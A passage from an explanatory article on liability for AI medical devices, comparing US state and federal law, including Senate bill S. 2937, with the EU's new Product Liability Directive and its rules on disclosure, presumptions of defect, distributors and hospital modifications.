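| Clinician | Care fell below the professional standard, or the patient did not give valid consent | A surgeon cuts although the screen plainly contradicts the view through the camera |

In the United States, these claims mostly fall under state law. Federal law blocks many claims against makers of devices that went through premarket approval, but far fewer against makers of devices with 510(k) clearance. Ralph's lawyer worried that a court would dismiss her claim on grounds like these. A Senate bill, S. 2937, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal basis for claims. Eric Hudson, a lawyer writing on the *Drug and Device Law* blog, thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form.

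The EU is changing its rules more substantially. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to cover products put on the market before then. The new directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that it introduces later through an update.

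Proving a defect in complex software is difficult, so the directive helps claimants. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

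These rules apply only once a claim is in court, so they would not have let Ralph question Acclarent before suing, but they would have given the company a stronger reason to produce its records afterwards. Acclarent's argument that it was only a distributor would matter in Europe too, because a distributor is normally liable only if it fails to identify the manufacturer or another responsible company within a month of being asked.

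National law, not the directive, governs negligence by hospitals and doctors. However, under the directive, a hospital that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can be liable as a manufacturer. Choosing among thresholds that the manufacturer offers should not create this liability, but retraining the software on data from the hospital's own patients might. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI.

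Stricter liability for manufacturers could encourage better testing, but it could also push them to set thresholds low, because a patient with a missed cancer has an obvious injury and a scan to show the court. The 82-year-old with the tiny prostate cancer would struggle to sue the software's maker over his needless biopsy, since the software had correctly marked a cancer.
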